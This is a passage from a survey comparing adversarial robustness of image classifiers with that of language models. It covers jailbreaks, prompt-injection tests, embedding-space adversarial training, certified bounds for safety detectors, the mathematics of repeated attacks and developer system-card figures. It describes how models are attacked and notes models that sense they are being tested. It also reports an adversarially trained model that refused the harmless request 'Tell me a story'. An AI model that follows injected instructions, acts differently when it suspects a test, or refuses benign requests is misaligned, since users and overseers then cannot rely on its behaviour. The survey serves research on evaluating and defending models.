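Buyers also cannot infer robustness from a model's general ability. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, attacked two open models with PGD on questions from VQAv2. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate than LLaVA-1.5-13B on clean pictures but lost less accuracy under attack, especially when larger perturbations were allowed. Part of the smaller loss may be due to its lower accuracy on clean pictures, and PGD is weaker than the ensemble attack that changed the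 comparison between FARE and AdvXL.

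## Language models

Researchers can attack a vision-language model through its image input, under the same kind of limit on pixel changes that they use for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Text-only models have no pixels to change, so researchers have to replace much of the CIFAR-10 test rather than scale it up.

### What text lacks

An image is close to continuous. Changing a pixel's green value from 120 to 121 hardly changes the picture. Text consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and no token is halfway between "cat" and "truck".

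Changes within the CIFAR-10 budget also almost never alter an image's correct label. A limit on the number of changed words doesn't ensure this for text, because adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a film review, while adding a long irrelevant paragraph may leave the meaning unchanged.

Every CIFAR-10 image has one correct label, as does every email in a spam classification task. A chatbot, however, can answer a request acceptably in many ways, and people may disagree about whether a particular reply is harmful.

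On CIFAR-10, a high enough loss guarantees a wrong answer. Once the loss passes ln 10, or about 2.30, the correct label has a probability below 0.1, so at least one of the other nine labels must have a higher probability. For a chatbot, researchers often compute the loss from the probability of one reply chosen in advance. This loss is only a rough guide to failure, because the model might give an equally harmful reply in other words, or begin as expected and then write something harmless.

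Text is harder even though an attacker can have far fewer possible inputs to choose from than on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 budget allows 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, versions of one picture. If an attacker may add 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000, there are 128,000²⁰, or about 10¹⁰², possible additions. Matching the number of versions of the picture would take about 740 added tokens, roughly a page of text.

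PGD can search the larger space because one gradient shows which way to move all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. In a language model, the gradient shows how the loss would change if a token's vector moved slightly, but there is usually no other token nearby. If each token were a single number, with the current token at 1 and the next one at 3, the slope of the loss at 1 would be a poor guide to the loss at 3.

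A limit of 20 tokens also lacks the justification that the pixel budget has. Chen, Wei and colleagues point out in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) that 20 tokens can turn a harmful request into a harmless one, for instance by asking the model to refuse and explain the danger. A safety detector would then be right to change its verdict.

### The case that progress has become harder

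*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) argues that the move to language models has made robustness problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. It supports this with examples from six research areas, including jailbreaks, data poisoning and removing knowledge from trained models.

Their point about definitions concerns both harm, which has no formal definition, and the limits on the attacker. An attack on an image classifier is interesting only if the correct label stays the same, since replacing a cat with a dog should change the classifier's answer. Researchers therefore keep the altered image close to the original. A chatbot should never give certain replies, whatever the input, so an attack on it has no original to stay close to. Some studies even let the attacker retrain the model. This would make the problem trivial for an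 image classifier, because an attacker who can change the weights can make the accuracy as low as they like.

Prompt injections are instructions hidden in material that a model reads while doing a task. Robustness to them is easier to evaluate when success is clearly defined, because a researcher can check, for example, whether the model sent an unauthorised email. Evaluation is still difficult because the attacker can write anything, and the model may read several documents and use several tools before it acts.

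The problems are harder to solve because defenders can't search reliably for the worst input. Automated attacks find worse cases than people do on images, but Rando and colleagues report that people still outperform automated methods on language models and that searches over tokens are extremely inefficient. Developers therefore train against attacks they already know, with no equivalent of the pixel budget for deciding what else to cover.

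Evaluation often depends on a second language model that judges whether a reply is harmful. Suppose this judge misses one harmful reply in ten, and a defence uses the same judge to block replies. The evaluation then counts every reply that gets through as harmless, so the measured failure rate is zero even though up to a tenth of the harmful replies still reach the user. A defence can also score perfectly by refusing every request, so researchers have to measure usefulness too, over an open-ended range of tasks. Unannounced updates to commercial models can make a result impossible to repeat.

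Rando and colleagues discuss four opposing views, including the view that the field is finally working on real security instead of a toy problem. They accept that small pixel perturbations were a simplification, and that researchers could have set similar limits for text but mostly chose not to. This objection affects how the facts are interpreted more than the facts themselves, since a real problem can be both more worthwhile and harder to measure than a toy one.

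Another view is that jailbreaks are a conceptually simpler problem than adversarial images. An image classifier must label guacamole as guacamole but never give that label to a cat, whereas a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs altogether. Rando and colleagues reply that the same information can appear in many forms, including answers to a series of questions that each look harmless. Some defences check the model's internal state for signals that precede a harmful reply. Detectors of adversarial images worked in a similar way, and later attacks defeated them.

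Some researchers think layers of protection around a model may make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues agree that such layers protect users, but warn that outsiders have difficulty testing complicated and secret systems. Others point out that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. The reply is that typical attacks may fail more often while the worst ones still succeed.

The version accepted for the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 has a stronger title, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, but its abstract contains the same three-part argument. The title goes further than that argument supports, because if nobody can measure worst-case robustness well, it is difficult to show either progress or a lack of it.

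Rando and colleagues propose a remedy that is more useful for comparing language models with CIFAR-10. They recommend that scientific work on robustness focus on narrow, formal problems, and that papers about real security harms state that purpose. CIFAR-10 shows the benefit of a narrow, formal problem. Robustness on it remains unsolved, but the fixed limit on perturbation size allowed researchers to establish that robust accuracy had risen from 44.04% to 73.71%.

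### Model size

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) turned language models into classifiers for six narrow tasks, such as detecting spam and deciding whether a film review is positive. They tested Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. The attacker could add a fixed number of tokens, ten in the main test. In two tasks, the added tokens could not change the correct label by design. For the other four, the team checked samples by hand.

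The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts that the attack makes the model misclassify. On film reviews, it fell from almost 100% for the smallest Pythia model to under 20% for the largest. But on spam, the attack succeeded more often against a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million, and on a task that involved comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Larger Qwen models were more robust on some tasks but not on others.

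Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, tested attacks on models that detect biased text. Averaged over three datasets, the attacks succeeded 44%, 41% and 44% of the time against three increasing sizes of GPT-2. When the team first trained the models on a related dataset, attacks usually became more successful, though the increase was often smaller for larger models. This is minor evidence because the models are small and old, but it is consistent with Howe and colleagues' finding that size alone is unreliable protection.

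Adversarial training was much more dependable. Howe and colleagues repeatedly attacked the current model, added 200 of the resulting texts to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from this pool and clean text. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% at every model size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same robustness but more computation in total, because each round used more.

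The claim that adversarial training improves robustness therefore holds for text classifiers, as it did for ImageNet. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed level or improved, whereas robust CIFAR-10 networks lose 7.59 points of clean accuracy on average. The text tasks may explain some of this difference, since even the smallest Pythia model was already 98% accurate on spam, and adding ten tokens may be a less demanding test than changing every pixel.

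Small changes to the threat model also reduced the trained models' robustness unevenly. The models were trained against attacks that added tokens at the end of a text. When the attacker instead inserted the tokens nine tenths of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. When the attacker put them at the beginning, no model resisted reliably. By contrast, an ImageNet network trained only against ℓ∞ perturbations kept much of its robustness against ℓ2 ones, so robustness to one type of attack may carry over to other types less well in text than in images.

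Howe and colleagues then plotted the computation an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate against the computation used for adversarial training, both on logarithmic scales. A slope of 1 would mean that doubling the defender's computation forces the attacker to double theirs. The slopes were below 1 at every model size they studied. With a slope of 0.5, for example, a defender who used four times as much computation would force the attacker only to double theirs. The attacker therefore gains an advantage if both sides keep doubling their computation.

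However, larger models started from a better position. If that trend continued, attacking a very large model could eventually take more compute than defending it, but this is an extrapolation from models of up to about 12 billion parameters.

In the CIFAR-10 scaling law, larger adversarially trained networks are also more robust, with a predicted plateau near 90%. Text has no equivalent plateau yet, because the figures depend on how much text the attacker may add and how long the search runs. On CIFAR-10, extra computation beyond AutoAttack hardly lowers the scores of adversarially trained networks at the usual ℓ∞ budget, but attack success against the language models kept rising smoothly with computation, even after adversarial training. A text robustness score therefore means little unless the attack's computation is reported with it.

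### Reasoning time

Recent language models can also use more computation on each answer by writing out intermediate reasoning. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how much computation OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini used, without adversarially training either model for the tasks.

The clearest results came from tasks with an unambiguous answer. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while an attacker who controlled part of the prompt tried to make it answer 42. In another, it had to answer a question from a web page that contained hostile instructions. The attack success rate usually fell towards zero as reasoning time grew. In some tests it first rose, perhaps because a model with very little reasoning time couldn't work out what the attacker wanted.

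More reasoning did not reliably help with requests for harmful information. An automated attacker could often find a version of the request that no longer clearly broke the rules, but the judge still counted the answer as harmful. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous rules rather than a failure of reasoning. Whatever the explanation, the result supports Rando and colleagues' concern that the success of an attack is not well defined.

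Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of reasoning time, without knowing which level they faced. For each level, the table shows how often prompts that had worked at the other levels also worked, and the average number of attempts per new success.

| Reasoning level | Success of prompts from other levels | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 36% | 11.0 |
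| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (most) | 19% | 22.6 |

The longest reasoning roughly doubled the attackers' work but did not stop them. The top three reasoning levels resisted prompts from other levels about equally well, with 80 prompts tested at each.

The study also tested a version of o1 that accepts images. Its accuracy on adversarial photographs, with changes of up to 16/255, rose as its reasoning time increased. These photographs had been prepared to fool Google's Bard, so the result is not comparable with CIFAR-10 robust accuracy, which is measured with attacks on the tested network itself. Accuracy on the unaltered photographs also rose, so some of the gain may reflect better recognition in general.

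*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) later narrowed the claim. It found that longer reasoning also makes smaller open models more robust, but only if the attacker can't see the intermediate steps. When the steps were visible, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust, so the threat model can determine whether longer reasoning helps or hurts.

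*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning improves robustness more when the attacked inputs resemble the model's training data. In its experiments, models that were already robust gained the most, and less robust models began to benefit when the attack budget was reduced. If this is right, longer reasoning supplements adversarial training but can't replace it.

Compared with adversarial training, the approach used on CIFAR-10, longer reasoning has the advantage of not requiring the developer to specify which changes an attacker may make. For images, the perturbation budget specifies those changes, but nobody can list every way of rewriting a request. With longer reasoning, the model still needs the rules and must be able to tell instructions from other text.

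### Adversarial training in embedding space

Adversarial training on text is slow when every attack has to search through combinations of tokens. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, avoided the search by returning to a continuous input. A language model first converts each token v into a list of numbers E(v), its embedding. During training, the attack changes these numbers directly:

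E(v₁) + δ₁, …, E(vₙ) + δₙ, with ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε for every token i

Attacks that alter a language model's token embeddings use the ℓ2 budget from image classification, applied separately to each token. Xhonneux and colleagues set this budget, ε, between 5% and 10% of the average length of an embedding vector. Ordinary users can't submit altered embeddings, so these attacks are used only for training.

Image training raises the loss on the correct label. Here each training example contains a harmful request x, a safe reply y and a harmful reply ŷ. The perturbation makes ŷ as likely as possible, and training then adjusts the weights θ to solve

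min_θ E [ −ln P_θ(y | x + δ) + ln P_θ(ŷ | x + δ) ]

The first term rewards the safe reply, and the second penalises the harmful one. Training on these terms alone could teach the model to refuse everything, so the method, called CAT, also trains on ordinary conversations. A variant called CAPO replaces these conversations with a penalty on large departures from the original model.

Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and tested them with attacks that use real text. They calculated that their training took 299 times less computation than R2D2, an earlier method that attacks real tokens. One weight update took 3.2 seconds, compared with 1,568 for R2D2.

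Robustness from this training carried over to attacks on text, even though the training perturbations were limited to 10% of an embedding's length and an attacker who replaces a token typically changes the embedding by much more. One kind of attack succeeded 40% of the time against the model trained with R2D2 and 10% of the time against the same kind of model trained with CAT. Phi-3-Mini trained with CAPO resisted every attack in the main test. Fine-tuning with the same objective but no perturbations gave no improvement, which suggests that the perturbations were responsible for the robustness.

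The evidence is limited. The tests used only 40 harmful requests, and no successes in 40 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. CAT reduced one attack's success rate to 10% on one model, but the same attack still often succeeded against two others. Across versions of one model, robustness to changed embeddings and robustness to real text had a correlation of 0.99, but the published p-value of 0.0075 suggests that only four versions were compared.

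As with image models, larger training budgets made the models more robust but less useful. The loss of usefulness is easier to overlook in a chatbot, because many standard tests of knowledge leave out the formatting that a chatbot normally receives. The R2D2 model did reasonably well on standard tests, but with that formatting it refused "Tell me a story" and accepted "Could you please tell me a story?" It had apparently learned to refuse a style of sentence. A loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 can't be missed in this way, because clean accuracy and robustness are measured on the same 10,000 images.

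*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) describes later versions of the method that perturb the model's intermediate signals instead of its embeddings. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes another extension, MixAT, which adds some attacks on real tokens at a similar running time. It also reports a result by Fu and colleagues that, for attacks that add text, the length a model can resist grows with the square of the length used in training.

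*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives a theoretical account of why adversarial training on embeddings protects against attacks on text. It analyses a model that learns a linear rule from examples in its prompt. This simplification makes the mathematics manageable, but a chatbot's decision to refuse a request is much more complicated than a linear rule.

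### Bounds on worst-case robustness

The distinction between upper and lower bounds on robustness also applies to text. For the upper bound, Chen and colleagues attacked three open language models with 50 harmful requests, assuming the attacker knew everything about the defence. With four deterministic defences, robustness was 0% in all but one case, where it was 2%. With three randomised defences, robustness appeared to be between 62% and 88%.

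Chen and colleagues don't believe the higher robustness figures. They expected true robustness to be low because the attacker could add 20 tokens, enough to change what a request means. Randomness had probably disrupted the attacker's search, as it did in several evaluations of CIFAR-10 defences.

For the lower bound, they adapted randomised smoothing to safety detectors, which classify a request as harmful or safe. Instead of adding noise to pixels, text smoothing randomly hides or replaces tokens and averages the detector's verdicts over many copies. The simplest case, hiding tokens, shows why a guarantee is possible:

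1. Hide each token with probability β. If the attacker has changed d tokens, all of them are hidden with probability βᵈ.
2. When they are all hidden, the detector receives exactly what it would have received from the original request. The attack can therefore affect at most a share 1 − βᵈ of the copies.
3. If the detector flags a share p of the original's copies as harmful, it must still flag at least p − (1 − βᵈ) after the attack.

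If p is 1, β is 0.9 and the threshold for a harmful verdict is 0.5, the guarantee covers up to six changed tokens, because 0.9⁶ is about 0.53, which is above the threshold, and 0.9⁷ is about 0.48, which is below it. But the detector then has to recognise a harmful request with 90% of it hidden. Image smoothing has the same tradeoff between the size of the guarantee and the difficulty of recognising the input.

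Chen and colleagues calculate the bound for more general kinds of randomness by considering the worst possible detector. This detector must flag the required share p of the copies of the original text, and it picks the copies least likely to arise from the attacked text. Choosing these copies is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one fills a limited space with the most valuable items. The same reasoning gives the formula for images when the noise is Gaussian.

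The method guaranteed that a detector based on GPT-4o would withstand an average of 2.02 changed tokens anywhere in the request, and that one based on Llama-3-8B would withstand an average of 6.41 substitutions in a set region at the end. These guarantees cover only small changes, and they apply to the detectors' verdicts, not to everything a chatbot might write. The true robustness could lie anywhere in the wide range between these guarantees and the attack results.

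The need to test each defence with attacks adapted to it has carried over from CIFAR-10 to language models more completely than any score or defence. In 2025, such attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of 12 recent language-model defences, although most of the 12 had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

### Shared directions as a cause of vulnerability

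The results so far show which methods help, but not whether image models and language models are vulnerable for the same reason. One proposed common cause is superposition. Many researchers think a network represents each feature, such as "striped" or "written in French", as a direction in the space of its internal signals. In superposition, some of these directions overlap, which lets the network represent more features than the space has dimensions.

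Overlap causes interference. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, the network's reading of feature j is

aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

The sum is usually small because few features are active at once. But suppose feature j overlaps by 0.05 with each of 200 other features, and an attacker activates all 200 at a strength of 0.05. The unwanted total is 200 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.5, half as strong as a feature that is present at strength 1. Many small changes add up, as they did for the simple classifier attacked through thousands of pixels.

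*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage and colleagues, found that vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed in very small artificial networks. They were hesitant to say how much superposition explains the vulnerability of real networks.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) varied both superposition and robustness in toy networks that represented 100 features in 20 dimensions. Increasing superposition made the networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples, and adversarial training reduced superposition. However, adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition predicted.

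In a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on ImageNet, the researchers could test whether adversarial training reduces superposition, but not whether changing superposition affects robustness, because they had no way to change it in a real network. They also couldn't measure superposition directly, so they trained a second network to rebuild the classifier's internal signals from a few features at a time, which should be easier when there is less superposition. The signals were easier to rebuild in adversarially trained classifiers. This fits the superposition explanation, but adversarial training may also simplify a network's signals in other ways.

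Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived the best attack on a toy network from its overlapping feature directions. The perturbations found by PGD had cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted attack, compared with about 0 for random perturbations. The share of attacks that transferred between separately trained networks rose from 5% to 98% as their feature arrangements became more similar.

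Stevinson and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two other image sets. A network with 384 dimensions can represent ten classes without overlap, so they inserted a narrow layer before the output. At its narrowest, this layer had a fifth as many dimensions as there were classes, or two for CIFAR-10. Attacks on these networks had the predicted structure. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't necessary for it.

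Language models seem to meet the conditions for superposition more naturally than CIFAR-10 classifiers do. Llama 3 8B, for instance, chooses among more than 128,000 tokens using vectors with 4,096 dimensions, so the tokens' directions must overlap. Stevinson and colleagues cite this to illustrate how common superposition is, while they test attacks on toy networks and image classifiers. The overlap shows that the proposed cause of adversarial vulnerability is present in a language model, but not that jailbreaks depend on it.

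Competing explanations can also predict the same observations. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) trained networks on pictures that had wrong labels and had been altered to make a classifier favour those labels. The networks still learned to classify ordinary pictures. One explanation is that adversarial perturbations contain faint patterns that also predict the label in ordinary pictures. Gorton and Lewis suggest instead that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features.

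*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, cautions that a formula for the best attack isn't enough to show that superposition causes the vulnerability. A stronger test on a language model would be to reduce the overlap between the directions involved in refusing a request, while leaving the model's other abilities intact, and check whether jailbreaks then succeed less often.

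## Deployed products

Most of the tests described so far attack a model directly. People who use ChatGPT or Claude reach the model through a product, which may add:

- a system prompt, or standing instructions from the developer
- filters that check requests and replies
- account controls, such as identity checks, usage limits and bans
- tools for searching the web, running code or sending email
- memory of earlier conversations
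- updates that users can't see

Some of the components that a deployed product adds to a model stop attacks that would work on the model alone, while others create new ways to attack it. A model's robustness score can therefore understate or overstate the robustness of the product.

### One model, two products

Anthropic sells one underlying model as two products, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable is broadly available, and its filters block high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research. Organisations can apply for access to Mythos, which has looser safeguards. When Fable's filters block a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it if it concerns cybersecurity, and Claude Opus 5 answers it if it concerns biology. Testing Fable with harmful requests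 may therefore measure the combined behaviour of three models and Fable's filters.

Filters can make a product more robust than its model. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to 2% of attacks, and a filter catches 90% of harmful replies. If the filter's errors are unrelated to the model's, 0.2% of attacks succeed. If the attacks that fool the model also tend to fool the filter, the figure could be as high as 2%. Testing the model and the filter separately can't show which case applies.

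Tests of whole products show that safeguards added to a model can matter a lot. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 scenarios with the product's protections on, compared with 3.7% without them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model also handled harmful requests better with the system prompt used on claude.ai than through the API without it.

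A deployed product can treat users differently, whereas a CIFAR-10 classifier gives the same answer whoever submits the picture. OpenAI, for example, applies stricter rules to accounts it considers higher risk, in addition to using the model's own refusals, filters and later detection of misuse.

The benefit of an added safeguard depends on the model. OpenAI gives its agents a policy that lists actions needing the user's approval, such as certain purchases. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of this policy on workplace tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. The policy lowered the rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Astra leaked data at about the same rate with the policy (4.5%) as without it (4.3%).

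Filters also block some harmless requests, which is comparable to a classifier losing clean accuracy. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing and says that the safeguards are just as robust. Users can check from their own experience whether blocks have fallen much more easily than they can check whether the safeguards are as robust.

Tools and memory can lower robustness. Besides what its user types, an agent reads web pages and emails that strangers wrote, and it can act on them. Memory can carry a hostile instruction from one conversation into later ones. A model that is safe with one set of tools may be vulnerable with another. VentureBeat reports that one prompt-injection attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated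 a graphical interface with extended reasoning and no safeguards.

### Repeated attempts

Robust accuracy is an average over test images, but an attacker may need only one image that the network gets wrong. The best CIFAR-10 network has a robust accuracy of 73.71%. If an attacker could use any of ten randomly chosen images, the chance that at least one was vulnerable would be 1 − 0.7371¹⁰, or about 95%.

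A chatbot usually chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that failed once may work later, as with the randomised CIFAR-10 defences. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.1%, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. To keep that chance below 1%, the developer would have to reduce p to about 0.001%. Showing with 95% confidence that p is that low would take about 300,000 independent attempts with no successes.

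Real attempts are not independent. The table compares measured success rates with those the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate. The figures for Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 come from *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026). Those for Opus 4.5 come from *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* (The Decoder), and those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat.

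| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |

The formula works fairly well for 10 or 15 attempts and badly for 100 or more. One likely reason is that some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attempts succeed 1% of the time on one task in ten and never on the other nine. The average success rate is still 0.1%, but 1,000 attempts on each task would succeed on only about 10% of tasks, instead of the 63% the formula predicts. Further attempts would hardly raise that figure, because nearly all the vulnerable tasks would already have been attacked successfully.

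An attacker who learns from failures succeeds more often than the formula predicts. If the chance of success starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 73%. It would be 5% if the attempts were independent and each had a 0.1% chance of success.

Detection and bans work in the defender's favour. If each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability q, an attacker who keeps trying until they succeed or are banned has a success probability of

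p / (p + (1 − p)q)

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding and a 1% chance of getting the attacker banned, an attacker has a 9% chance of succeeding before being banned, however many attempts they are willing to make. But the developer has to consider everyone who might try, and if ten such attackers work separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is 61%. Bans also matter less for prompt injection, because the account belongs to the victim rather than to whoever wrote the hostile text.

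### What developers measure

Developers publish a system card with most major models, describing the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes several measures of robustness. One is the share of a fixed set of known jailbreak prompts that the model refuses with its production safeguards off. An automated attacker wrote these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, which partly explains those models' low scores.

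A harder jailbreak test uses attackers that adapt during a conversation. The attackers get n attempts, and the model passes only if it resists all of them. OpenAI had not used these attackers in training, so Astra's improvement over earlier models is better evidence of general robustness than a high score against attacks used in training.

OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red, so adversarial training is now part of developing a commercial product. In OpenAI's own prompt-injection test, which also uses GPT-Red, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, an 18-fold reduction in failures. The security firm Gray Swan ran a separate test with 1,810 selected attacks. The attacks' estimated success rate over 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra, a threefold reduction. OpenAI's test may be easier for Astra because it resembles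 the training, much as a CIFAR-10 network can look strongest against the attack it was trained on.

Google has released fewer comparable figures. According to Hindustan Times' *AI and cybersecurity weekly*, Google described its Gemini 4 Argon model as resilient to prompt injections but gave no figure. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that Gray Swan's public tracker later listed attack success rates of 2.3% for Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, another Google model. Without knowing the number of attempts, nobody can compare these rates with Claude's 2.0% or Astra's 8.5%.

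The form of the attack can change the ranking of models too. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 commercial models with single prompts and with conversations of several turns. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives these success rates:

| Model | Single prompt | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
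| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Nova Micro is by far the weakest of these five models against single prompts but the third most robust over several turns. Grok's rate over several turns fell from 88.3% to 43.5% when reasoning was switched on, so a single setting can matter as much as the choice of model. Cisco has a commercial interest in finding that models need extra protection, but that wouldn't explain why the models rank differently against single prompts than over several turns.

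Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a Safety Index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers. The index gives more weight to refusing harmful requests. Closed models are tested through their makers' own services, but open models are run without safety filters, so a closed model's lead may come partly from its filters.

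The table sets some of these measures beside robust accuracy.

| Test | Result | What the figure counts | Attempts | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBench, best CIFAR-10 network | 73.71% | Images classified correctly despite every attack tried | Thousands of search steps per image | None |
| OpenAI's injection test, GPT-6 Astra | 99.79% | Attacks resisted, averaged per query | 1 | Not specified |
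| Gray Swan's injection test, GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | Chance that at least one attack works, averaged over scenarios | 15 | On |
| Anthropic's graphical-interface test, Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% / 57.1% | Chance that at least one attack works | 200 | Off / on |
| Cisco's test, Gemini 3 Pro | 73.3% | Multi-turn attacks that work | 1 conversation | None added |

None of these product figures can be converted into a robust accuracy. Astra's 8.5% implies a 91.5% average chance of withstanding 15 attempts from a fixed collection of attacks, but no budget limits what else an attacker might write. OpenAI also reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, but that is a different quantity and the match is a coincidence.

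*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) defines the attack success rate as the share of altered images that a network misclassifies. Subtracting this rate from 100% gives the network's accuracy on those images, because each has one correct label. The conversion is less simple for agents and chatbots, because an agent that resists an injection may still fail at the user's task, and people may disagree about whether a chatbot's reply is harmful.

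Unlike CIFAR-10 networks, recent models sometimes express suspicion that they are being tested. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 did so more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

### Results for a dated version

A CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench is a fixed file of weights, which another team can download and retest years later. The developer of a product can change the model, the system prompt or the filters without changing the product's name. Rando and colleagues point out that outsiders often can't tell which version they are testing. Developers also tend to patch a product soon after researchers report an attack.

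Claude Fable 5 illustrated the problem at its launch in June 2026. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Anthropic planned to give worse answers, without telling the user, to requests that seemed aimed at developing competing frontier models. Critics objected that researchers would not be able to benchmark the model properly. Anthropic soon reversed the decision and said it would openly pass such requests to Claude Opus 4.8. In the same period, the question "What is protein?" triggered Fable's filters one day but received a normal answer by the time the article appeared.

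Published scores also change. OpenAI revised the Astra card on three dates in the month of its release, once to correct health scores from a misconfigured test. OpenAI also warns that the card's comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of those models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists several corrections made in the first two weeks after release.

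Schneier quotes Anthropic's card, which gives a 20.0% success rate for 15 attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol on Gray Swan's benchmark, while OpenAI's card gives 27.0%. Different model versions, attack sets or settings could explain the 7-point gap. The gap is almost as large as Astra's 8.5%, so comparing figures across cards can be seriously misleading.

A newer version of a model isn't always more robust. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after finding that their resistance to jailbreaks had fallen.

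### Official guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the current edition of its adversarial machine-learning taxonomy in March 2025. The taxonomy gives developers common names for attacks, including evasion, poisoning and prompt injection, and describes defences and their limits. It is voluntary and sets no minimum score.

The EU AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately robust and secure, with measures against poisoned data and adversarial examples where appropriate. It does not specify a norm, perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy. Under a July 2026 amendment, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

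Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to carry out and document adversarial testing. The European Commission has had the power to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026.

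## Evidence needed before a claim is extended

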